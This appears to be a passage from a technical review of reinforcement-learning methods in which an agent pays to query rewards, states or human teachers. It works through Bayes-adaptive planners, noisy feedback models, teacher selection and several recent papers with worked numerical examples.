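Suppose the evaluator of the risky arm reports the wrong result 10% of the time. A good arm then produces a reported success with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a bad arm with probability 0.26. Starting from b = 0.5, a reported success raises the belief to 0.74 instead of 0.8. The gain from the answer falls from 0.09 to 0.072 per later round, so the first query becomes worthwhile at eight rounds instead of seven. An evaluator who was wrong half the time would provide no information.

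Errors also make beliefs more complicated. In Boutilier's model, suppose a utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the user says it is above 0.5. A reliable answer cuts the range in half and leaves a single uniform density. With an error rate of 3%, the upper half has probability 0.97 and the lower half 0.03, so the system has to keep both. Each question can double the number of components, up to 1,024 after ten questions, so the system has to drop or merge some.

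Doshi and colleagues assume an error rate of 0.3 even when the expert is reliable, because their agent has at most a few hundred sampled models and none matches every answer. Discarding each model that disagrees with an answer could therefore eliminate all of them. Instead, the agent multiplies a model's weight by 0.7 when it agrees with an answer and by 0.3 when it disagrees. One disagreement reduces a model's weight relative to a model that agrees by a factor of only 2.3, but ten reduce it by a factor of nearly 5,000.

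*Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, by Cohn, Durfee and Singh, assumes that a person makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, rather than having a fixed error rate. The person recommends action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(α · Q(s, a)), where α measures the person's reliability. With α = 1, the person picks the better of two actions 95% of the time if their values differ by 3, but only 52% of the time if they differ by 0.1, so mistakes are most common when the worse action is almost as good.

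All these updates treat errors as independent. If a doctor misreads the same scan in the same way every time, asking again provides no new evidence, but the agent would become more confident each time it asked.

### When to ask, and what to do while waiting

An agent that can ask about any state has to decide both what to ask and when. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues value a question by how much the answer would improve the agent's policy if the agent could ask nothing else. They also test a rule that postpones the question until some possible answer would change the agent's next action.

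In a nine-state grid, postponing a question about transitions raised its average value from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent could wait to see which dangerous state it was near before asking about it. Postponing a question about rewards made no difference, since the agent benefited from knowing where the rewards were before it set out.

Waiting until the last moment works only if the answer is immediate. In Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, a busy operator may take several steps to reply. In the two-armed bandit, a delay simply leaves fewer rounds in which to use the answer. In an MDP, the agent may also do something irreversible before the answer arrives. It therefore has to choose a question q together with a temporary policy π to follow while it waits:

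Value(q, π) = −c(q) + E[reward while waiting] + E[V(s′, b′)].

Here s′ is the state the agent is in when the answer arrives, and b′ is its belief after hearing it. The agent knows the transitions, and its belief is a distribution over a finite list of reward functions. For each question, the planner finds the value of acting optimally after each possible answer. It uses these values as final rewards in an ordinary planning problem that ends when the answer arrives, and solves it for the best temporary policy. It then picks the best combination of question and policy. The calculation assumes that the agent will ask no further questions, although the agent can plan again after each reply.

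Cohn and colleagues test this on an agent that configures a machine with three components, each with three possible types. Choosing a component and then its type takes two steps, each step subtracts 0.2 from the reward, and the agent can't undo a choice. It can ask without penalty which type the operator would pick for a component, and the answer arrives two steps later.

The joint planner did best on average over 180 trials. It asked about a component it was unsure of and, while waiting for the answer, configured one it was more sure of. An agent that always stopped to wait did worse than one that never asked, because it lost more from the delay than it gained from the answer.

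Even this small problem had 382 combinations of question and answer to evaluate. The researchers grouped beliefs with similar mean rewards and calculated one value per group. With 20 groups, the planner did nearly as well using about 30% of the computation. Grouping was especially effective here because the 382 combinations led to only ten different beliefs.

### Choosing between whole policies

The agent can describe several policies and ask which the person prefers, instead of asking about one action. In *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017) study an agent that can ask one multiple-choice question with k options. The agent again knows the transitions and has a distribution over a finite list of reward functions. The person always answers correctly.

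The agent loses nothing by considering only questions about policies. For any question with k possible answers, the agent could find the best policy to follow after each answer and ask the person to choose among those k policies instead. The person would choose the one with the highest return under the true rewards, which is at least as good as the policy the agent would have followed after the original question.

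The best set of policies is the one that maximises

Σᵣ P(r) · max over π in the set of V(π, r),

where V(π, r) is the return of policy π if r is the true reward function. In the two-armed example with 20 rounds, suppose the agent offers "always safe" and "always risky" to someone who knows whether the risky arm is good. The answer reveals exactly which arm is better, so the agent's expected return before costs is 13, compared with 11.71 after a single reward query.

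There are usually too many policies to compare every set, so the planner starts with the best policy under the current belief and repeatedly adds the one that raises the total most, using mixed integer linear programming (a standard optimisation method). This guarantees at least 75% of the best possible value for two options, and about 63% for many. The guarantee can be weak, as in the example, where 75% of the best possible value of 13 is 9.75, less than the 10 the agent expects without asking. However, the procedure can't end up below 10, because its first policy already has that expected value.

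People may struggle to compare complete policies, so Zhang and colleagues convert the question into a choice between short sequences of actions from the same state. They look for sequences where the person's choice would best predict which policy that person would have chosen. In a simulated rock-collecting task, this did better than two existing methods when the question had two options, but the advantage shrank as the number of options grew. One existing method selected for large changes in belief, and the other for large disagreements between policies. Both could produce questions about distinctions that hardly affected the return.

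All these methods depend on a prior. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, instead choose questions to limit worst-case regret. Their agent asks which features of its environment it may change.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent may be able to choose between a cheap, unreliable answerer and an expensive expert. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) models this choice as a "hidden utility bandit". In each round, the agent either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. Pulling an arm produces an item whose utility counts towards the return, but the agent sees only the item, not its utility. A teacher compares two randomly chosen items and says which is better.

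Each teacher has a fee and a reliability β. The teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(i) − U(j)])),

where U is the utility function that all the teachers share. Freedman and colleagues turn the bandit into a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the utilities and each arm's distribution over items. They solve it with POMCPOW, a tree search that represents beliefs by weighted samples.

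A less reliable teacher can be more informative. Suppose a system that recommends research papers knows that benchmark papers are worth 5 to a student, but not whether applied papers are worth 6 or 8. A perfect teacher chooses the applied paper in both cases. A teacher with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time if it is worth 6 and 82% if it is worth 8, so the system can estimate the size of the difference from repeated answers.

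In the paper-recommendation experiment, the active planner collected more reward than agents that asked questions for a preset period and then stopped. But those agents had to learn from a teacher with β = 0.01, who would prefer an item worth 8 to one worth 1 only 51.7% of the time. The active planner could choose a nearly perfect teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much it gained from better timing. In a separate test, the planner collected more reward when it could choose its teacher than when it was assigned one at random, which is more direct evidence that choosing the teacher helps.

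The researchers also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial. The arms are vaccine A, vaccine B and no vaccine, with expected utilities of 7.5, 5.75 and 5 per patient. The items are symptoms, and the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests:

| Test | Reliability (β) | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | 0.31 |

The fees are based on prices of $1.20, $42 and $62. Freedman and colleagues say they multiplied these by 0.05, but the listed fees match a multiplier of 0.005.

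A test also uses up a round in which the agent could have treated a patient. If the best vaccine is worth 7.5, the full cost, including the lost round, is 7.506 for a survey and 7.81 for an RT-PCR test. The RT-PCR fee is about 50 times higher, but its full cost is only 4% higher, so this trial is a poor way to measure how well the planner trades price against reliability. In active reinforcement learning, by contrast, a query doesn't use up a round.

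The active planner identified vaccine A while running few tests, but an agent that chose arms at random and never tested earned slightly more reward. Freedman and colleagues point out that the random agent never learned which vaccine was best, which was one of the trial's goals. However, the POMDP's reward includes only patients' outcomes minus test fees, so the planner did slightly worse on the objective it was given. This suggests that it tested too much or used the results poorly, although a Bayes-optimal policy can also do badly on a single task that is unlikely under its prior.

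### Proposals that also serve as questions

When a coding assistant suggests an edit, it learns something about the user from whether they accept it. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) applies Bayes-adaptive planning to such proposals. If the user accepts, the task moves to the proposed state; otherwise, it stays in its current state. Proposals are free, but the assistant can make only a limited number.

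The user may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to check. Zhu and colleagues model the probability of acceptance as

σ(κ · [ΔV − ρ · g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

ΔV is the improvement the proposal would bring, and d is the proposal's distance from the current state. The function g turns distance into difficulty, ρ measures how much difficulty deters this user, and κ measures how consistently the user weighs benefit against difficulty. The assistant doesn't know the user's goal, ρ or κ, so it keeps a probability for each combination of the three on a grid.

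A proposal that the user will probably reject can be the most informative. Suppose ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2, but the response provides the most information about ρ at a distance of about 3, where the chance of acceptance is about 17%. Increasing the distance makes the response more sensitive to ρ, but once rejection is almost certain, the response provides little information.

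The planner, PROSE-PLAN, looks two proposals ahead. For each first proposal, it updates the belief after each possible response, then evaluates every second proposal in the same way. This takes O(|C|²|Y|²|Z|) operations, where |C| is the number of possible proposals, |Y| the number of responses and |Z| the number of grid points. With 18 proposals and two responses, the planner evaluates 18² × 2² = 1,296 combinations at each grid point. Looking one more step ahead would multiply this by 36.

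Zhu and colleagues tested the planner with 200 simulated users in each of two tasks. In the corridor task, a shared path splits into four branches, and the assistant has five proposals to reach the end of the user's preferred branch. In the probe-commit task, it has two proposals and can use the first to find out which of two goals the user prefers. The table shows how often each planner reached the preferred goal:

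| Planner | Corridor, hard-to-check proposals | Probe-commit |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| Looks two steps ahead, belief fixed | not tested | 55.5% |
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Looks two steps ahead, knows the user | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The probe-commit task isolates the benefit of planning over beliefs. PROSE-PLAN probed every time. The fixed-belief planner looks just as far ahead but never probes, because its plans assume that the first response will not change its belief.

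In the corridor, PROSE-PLAN did no better than simpler planners when proposals were easier to check, because those planners could propose distant states and the user would usually accept. The simulated users followed exactly the response model the planner assumed, so the tests don't show how well it would work with people who reject proposals for reasons outside that model.

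## Have later planning methods removed the limits on scale?

Several planners since BAMCP can handle much larger problems, including ones with continuous states and actions. But the papers on the belief-based planners below include no results on paid reward queries. One arXiv search for later work on BAMCP++ returned only the 2018 paper by Schulze and Evans and the 2012 paper on BAMCP, though it could have missed a replication or a direct successor.

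In short tasks, BAMCP++ can simulate how an agent earns back the cost of a query, but it no longer outperforms First-N when the number of episodes rises from 30 to 50. To remove this limit, a later method would have to simulate the agent's use of an answer over a longer period without vastly more computation.

### Sharing values between similar beliefs

In 2014, Guez and colleagues replaced BAMCP's tree, which stores a separate value for each history, with a single formula that estimates the value of any action under any belief. Their planner, BAFA, still draws one environment for each simulation, and it works as follows:

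1. Before planning, BAFA draws M possible environments, called particles, from the agent's current belief and gives each a weight of 1/M.
2. During a simulation, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the simulated observation in that particle's environment. The list of weights, z, represents the belief.
3. It estimates the value of action a in state s as zᵀWφ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a list of features of the state and action, and W is a matrix of numbers that it learns.
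4. After the simulation, it adjusts W to move the estimates along the path towards the returns that followed.

Similar beliefs have similar weights, so one simulation improves the estimates for beliefs it never reached.

For the risky arm from the earlier examples, two particles are enough, one with a good arm and one with a bad arm. After a success, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2 (rescaled to sum to 1). To estimate the arm's reward per round, BAFA needs to learn only two numbers, 0.8 for the good arm and 0.2 for the bad one. Weighting these numbers by the particle weights gives an estimate of 0.68 after a success and 0.32 after a failure, and BAFA can use every simulation that pulls the arm to learn them. BAFA also has no separate rollout policy, so its simulated agent can keep using an answer until the last round, while the agent in BAMCP's rollouts does not.

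To plan paid queries, BAFA would use a reward to update the weights only if the simulated agent had queried it. Guez and colleagues did not test this, but two of their tasks share part of the difficulty of planning paid queries. In one, the agent crosses unknown terrain. Its reward is the height of the ground, which it sees only where it stands. It starts on a small bump surrounded by lower ground, so it has to accept lower rewards to reach higher ground. BAMCP did well when planning a few steps ahead but had trouble with longer plans, which BAFA could handle.

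In the other task, the agent has to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Balancing gives a reward of either 1 or −1 per step, with equal probability, and the agent learns which it is when the pendulum enters a certain range of angles. Before then, balancing has an expected reward of 0, the same as everything else, so the planner has to simulate learning the reward and then acting on it. With 15,000 simulations each, BAFA balanced the pendulum in more than 80% of runs and BAMCP in about 35%. Thompson sampling and a planner that ignored its future beliefs almost never succeeded.

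The pendulum result is good evidence that sharing values helps a planner use information. But the information in that task is free, so the result doesn't show whether BAFA would pay for it. The particles could also become a problem when many rewards are unknown. If 15 state-action pairs each have an unknown success probability, 50 random particles are unlikely to include a close match to the true probabilities, and after many answers nearly all the weight would fall on a few poor matches.

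### Learned models and continuous spaces

Chen and colleagues extended planning over beliefs to continuous control tasks, such as making a simulated robot run. Their planner, Continuous BAMCP, is for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The records include the rewards, so the agent never has to make a paid reward query.

Continuous states are difficult for a tree search because simulations almost never reach the same state twice, so no node collects enough simulations. Progressive widening limits the number of next states under each action to about N^β after N visits, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, 100 visits produce about ten next states. Once the limit is reached, the search returns to the existing next state with the fewest visits instead of drawing a new one.

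Widening breaks root sampling when it sends simulations to the least-visited outcome already on its list. Root sampling gives each node the right mix of environments only if the sampled environment determines what happens next. Suppose a search used widening for a queried pull of the risky arm, and its list already contained both answers, 1 and 0. A simulation with a bad arm would then go to the node for 1 whenever that node had fewer visits. Of 1,000 simulations, each node would receive about 500, roughly half of them with a good arm. The belief that the arm is good should be 0.8 after a success but would stay near 0.5, so the search would assign no value to the query. A search needs widening, or something like it, if rewards can take any real value.

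Continuous BAMCP therefore updates the belief at every node. To make this cheap, Chen and colleagues train K neural-network models on the recorded data and represent the belief by one weight per model, starting at 1/K. After next state s′ and reward r, the weight of model i becomes

b′(i) ∝ b(i) · Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) · Rᵢ(r | s, a),

where Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the probabilities that model i gives to the next state and the reward. A version for paid rewards would simply leave out Rᵢ when the agent doesn't query.

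The method's penalty for disagreement between models would be harder to adapt. Chen and colleagues subtract it from the reward wherever the models' value estimates disagree, because all the models may be wrong where data is scarce. With paid rewards, a query would often be most informative in these places. The penalty also weights every model equally whatever the belief, so an answer during a simulation wouldn't reduce it.

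Chen and colleagues prove that after E simulations with a maximum depth of D, the error in the root value is at most

C₀ · E^(−γ₀) + γᴰ · ε_V,

except with a probability that shrinks exponentially as E grows. C₀ and γ₀ are positive constants, γ is the discount factor, and ε_V is the largest error in the learned value function that replaces rollouts. The bound measures the error against the best plan for the learned models with the penalty, which may not be the best plan for the real environment.

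The proof gives a very slow convergence rate for deep searches. The exponent starts at 1/3 near the bottom of the tree, and the recursion reduces it to at most 1/(4D) at the root. With D = 10, halving the first term would take at least 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as many simulations. The search may converge much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The second term matters more for paid queries. With γ = 0.99, searching ten steps ahead reduces the effect of the value function's error by only about 10%. If a query's benefit takes hundreds of steps to exceed its cost, most of that benefit comes after the last step in the search tree, so the planner will choose well only if the learned value function already accounts for it.

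Chen and colleagues used the planner to train policies for twelve tasks, with four datasets for each of three simulated robots. The policies scored an average of 80.3, compared with 76.5 for MOBILE, the best earlier method. In the main comparison with six other model-based or belief-based methods, they scored highest on five of the twelve tasks.

In three further tasks, the agent controlled a simulated nuclear-fusion plasma with 28 state variables and 14 control variables. The basic learner averaged a return of −71.0. Adding belief updates raised this to −28.0, and adding tree search raised it to −20.6, so most of the gain came from tracking which model fitted best. These problems are far larger than the small MDPs used to test BAMCP++, but they don't require the agent to give up reward early for information that helps it earn that reward back later.

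### Training a network to act like a planner

An agent can also plan in advance. Researchers train a neural network on many simulated tasks until it responds to evidence much as a planner would, and it then needs no search when it acts. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) compares networks of this kind with exact plans. The networks are transformers, the type behind current language models.

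In each task, the agent must identify which of four hypotheses is true. Six tools provide noisy evidence, and the agent can make at most two, three or four tool calls before answering. A correct answer earns δ^C, where C is the total cost of the calls and δ is between 0.96 and 0.995. Each call costs 1 or 2 units, so it reduces the final reward by between 0.5% and about 8%. The prompt gives the prior and the reliability of every tool, but the network has to combine the evidence itself.

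These tasks are small enough to solve exactly by working backwards through the Bellman equation. On 256 of them, the exact plan had an average value of 0.770, compared with 0.716 for looking one call ahead and 0.683 for the best fixed sequence of tools.

The researchers trained networks with different signals and tested them in 1,024 situations where the exact plan and one-step lookahead disagree:

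| Training signal | Same choice as exact plan | Same choice as one-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Progress after each call | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Imitation of the exact plan | 93.4% | 4.3% |

The first two networks tracked the evidence about equally well but differed in how they used it to choose. When the researchers decoded beliefs from the networks' internal activity, the normalised errors were 0.021 for the network trained on final results and 0.024 for the one trained on immediate progress.

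In another experiment, Wu and colleagues gave earlier calls some credit for later progress, multiplying that credit by a factor for each step of delay. Training favours one-step lookahead with a factor of 0 and the exact plan with a factor of 1. The trained networks switched from one-step lookahead to the exact plan at a factor between 0.5 and 0.7. In the situations tested, a factor of 0.95 was enough to make the training signal favour the same actions as the exact plan. But 0.95 would reduce the credit for a reward 30 rounds later to about 21%, so a query whose benefit comes much later would probably need a factor closer to 1.

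The evidence for deeper planning is weaker, because the network trained on final results was not much closer to the exact plan than to two-step lookahead. Wu and colleagues compared the network's action probabilities with each planner's on a broader set of 4,096 situations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities differed by 0.043 for the exact plan, 0.081 for two-step lookahead and 0.182 for one-step lookahead.

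Wu and colleagues also tested the same network with limits of six and eight calls. Its average return was 0.019 below the exact plan's with a limit of six and 0.028 below with a limit of eight. But the exact plan made only about three calls on average, and it made more than four in only 8% of tasks with the lower limit and 10% with the higher, so these tests included few long sequences.

The tool calls resemble paid queries because they have a cost and inform a later choice. But the agent uses that information in one final answer, whereas an agent that pays to observe rewards may need dozens of good choices to recover the cost. Training on total reward can fail when recovering the cost takes that many choices, as it did when RL² learned to pull only the sure arm.

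### Planning questions in a conversation

*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses tree search to help a conversational system find the product or film a user wants. The system, CUP, searches 300 candidates in at most five turns. It keeps a probability for each candidate, prompts a language model to suggest questions, and runs 50 simulations to choose between asking a question and making a recommendation.

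In the simulations, a correct recommendation adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 0.5, and each turn subtracts 0.1. CUP also adds a bonus of 0.2 times the expected fall in entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread. A question that splits the probability evenly between two answers reduces entropy by ln 2, or 0.69, so its bonus is 0.14. That is more than the 0.1 subtracted for the turn, so the search can identify a useful question without simulating how the system will use the answer.

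A bonus like this could make BAMCP query more, but it would also change the agent's objective. In Late Fork, for example, the agent would earn a bonus for learning the reward of a forced action, even though that knowledge couldn't affect any choice. The problem is smaller for CUP because the only uncertainty there is which candidate the user wants.

Ling and colleagues tested the search and the information bonus separately. The table shows how often each version found the right candidate:

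| Version | Beauty products | Fashion | Home products | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 53.4% | 50.6% | 57.3% | 52.0% |
| Most informative next action, no search | 65.2% | 65.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| Search, no information signal | 72.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 81.6% |
| Search with information signal | 82.1% | 83.4% | 84.1% | 89.8% |

Search without the information signal did better than choosing the most informative next action, so looking ahead helped on its own. However, a language model simulated the users, and CUP could collect its reward as soon as it made a correct recommendation. The test therefore shows that planning a few questions together helps, but it does not show a benefit from paying for an answer whose cost takes a long time to recover.

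### Paying to see the state

Work on agents that pay to observe their state, rather than their reward, comes closer to the original problem. *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (Nam, Fleming and Brunskill, 2021) studies an agent that can act without seeing its current state or pay to see it exactly. A doctor faces this choice when deciding whether to order a blood test before continuing a treatment.

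The researchers used a simulated sepsis patient with 720 possible states and episodes of up to five steps. Two of their methods planned with POMCP, the POMDP tree search that introduced root sampling. One observed every state for 1,000 episodes to learn how the environment works, and only then began to plan when to observe. The other planned its observations from the start. The table shows average returns after 2,000 episodes of training:

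| Method | Observation cost 0.1 | Observation cost 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Observe everything first, then plan with POMCP | 0.754 | 0.740 |
| Plan with POMCP from the start | 0.602 | 0.625 |
| Neural network with memory | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Always observe | 0.492 | 0.638 |

An agent that merely kept the patient alive and in hospital would earn 0.693, and only the method that began by observing everything did better. Like First-N, it paid for a fixed period at the start, so the planner did not have to discover that paying was worthwhile.

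The returns in the table exclude what the agent paid for observations while it was learning, although active reinforcement learning counts these costs from the first step. Observing five steps in each of 1,000 episodes costs up to 500 when each observation costs 0.1. The method earned 0.152 more per episode than planning from the start, so it could need about 3,300 more episodes to recover that amount, or fewer if we subtract what planning from the start spent on observations.

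Nam and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of episodes the first method needs to perform within ε of the best policy. The bound grows as S⁵A²H⁵/ε³, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the episode length. For the sepsis patient, with ε = 0.1, this is more than 10²² even without the constant and logarithmic factors. The experiment used only 1,000 episodes of exploration, so the theorem doesn't explain the method's success. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that POMCP will plan well, and POMCP made errors even when the researchers gave it the true model.

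Kapoor and Nair (2026), in *MDPs with a State Sensing Cost*, assume that the agent already knows how the environment works and ask only when it should observe its state. Each observation reveals the current state exactly, so the agent's belief depends only on the last state it observed and the actions it has taken since. With ten states, three actions and at most five unobserved actions in a row, there are 10 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 3,640 situations to plan for.

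Limiting the number of unobserved actions makes the problem finite. Kapoor and Nair use these smaller problems to calculate a lower bound on the cost of the best policy. For example, if a policy has an expected cost of 12 and the bound is 11.5, the policy costs at most 0.5 more than the best one. They also derive an observation cost below which the agent should always observe. Their planner, SPI, starts from a policy that always observes and searches for sequences of unobserved actions that lower the total cost. In their tests, it did better than leading general POMDP planners.

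This approach doesn't directly apply to rewards. One reward query gives evidence, often noisy, about only one action, so the agent remains uncertain about the others. The agent's belief depends on every answer so far and doesn't return to a small set of starting points. An agent that pays to see a changing state may also need to keep paying, but it usually benefits within a few steps.

A bound on the loss would be just as useful for paid rewards. One simple bound is the expected return of an agent that knows the true rewards, but it leaves out the cost of learning. In the 20-round example with the safe and risky arms, this bound is 1.79 above the return of the optimal plan, which queries once.

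### Confidence bonuses instead of planning over beliefs

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids planning over beliefs. In its model, a monitor determines whether the agent sees each reward. The monitor has its own states and actions, so the agent may have to press a button or walk to a place with a camera before it can see a reward. A paid query is a simple case in which the monitor has a single action for asking, with a reward of −c.

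The Monitored MBIE-EB algorithm estimates each unknown quantity from experience and adds a bonus for uncertainty. For the reward of action a in state s, the bonus is β/√N, where β sets its size and N counts only the visits where the agent saw that reward. With β = 1, the bonus is 0.5 after four such visits and 0.1 after 100.

If the agent can never see a particular reward, this bonus never shrinks, and the agent would keep trying to see that reward forever. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore make the algorithm assume the lowest possible value for any reward the agent has never seen. This could discourage the agent from trying actions whose rewards are hard, but not impossible, to see, so a second copy of the algorithm regularly takes over and directs the agent towards unseen rewards.

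The second copy deals with BAMCP's main difficulty by making the agent look for rewards whether or not a simulation shows that they are worth their cost. It needs no prior or deep search tree. But the algorithm is designed to observe every reward it can, so in Late Fork it would also pay for the rewards of forced actions. The observations it needs depend on the required confidence, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would also consider whether enough rounds remain to recover the cost.

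Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which the agent performs much worse than its target grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also report that their algorithm learned faster than an earlier one in more than 48 test environments. The guarantee holds even if the agent can never see some rewards, but the target is then the policy that would be best if those rewards were as low as possible.

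This target can differ from the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives either 5 or −1, but the agent can never find out which. Monitored MBIE-EB assumes −1 and eventually settles on the first action. A Bayesian agent that considers 5 and −1 equally likely expects 2 from the second action and always takes it.
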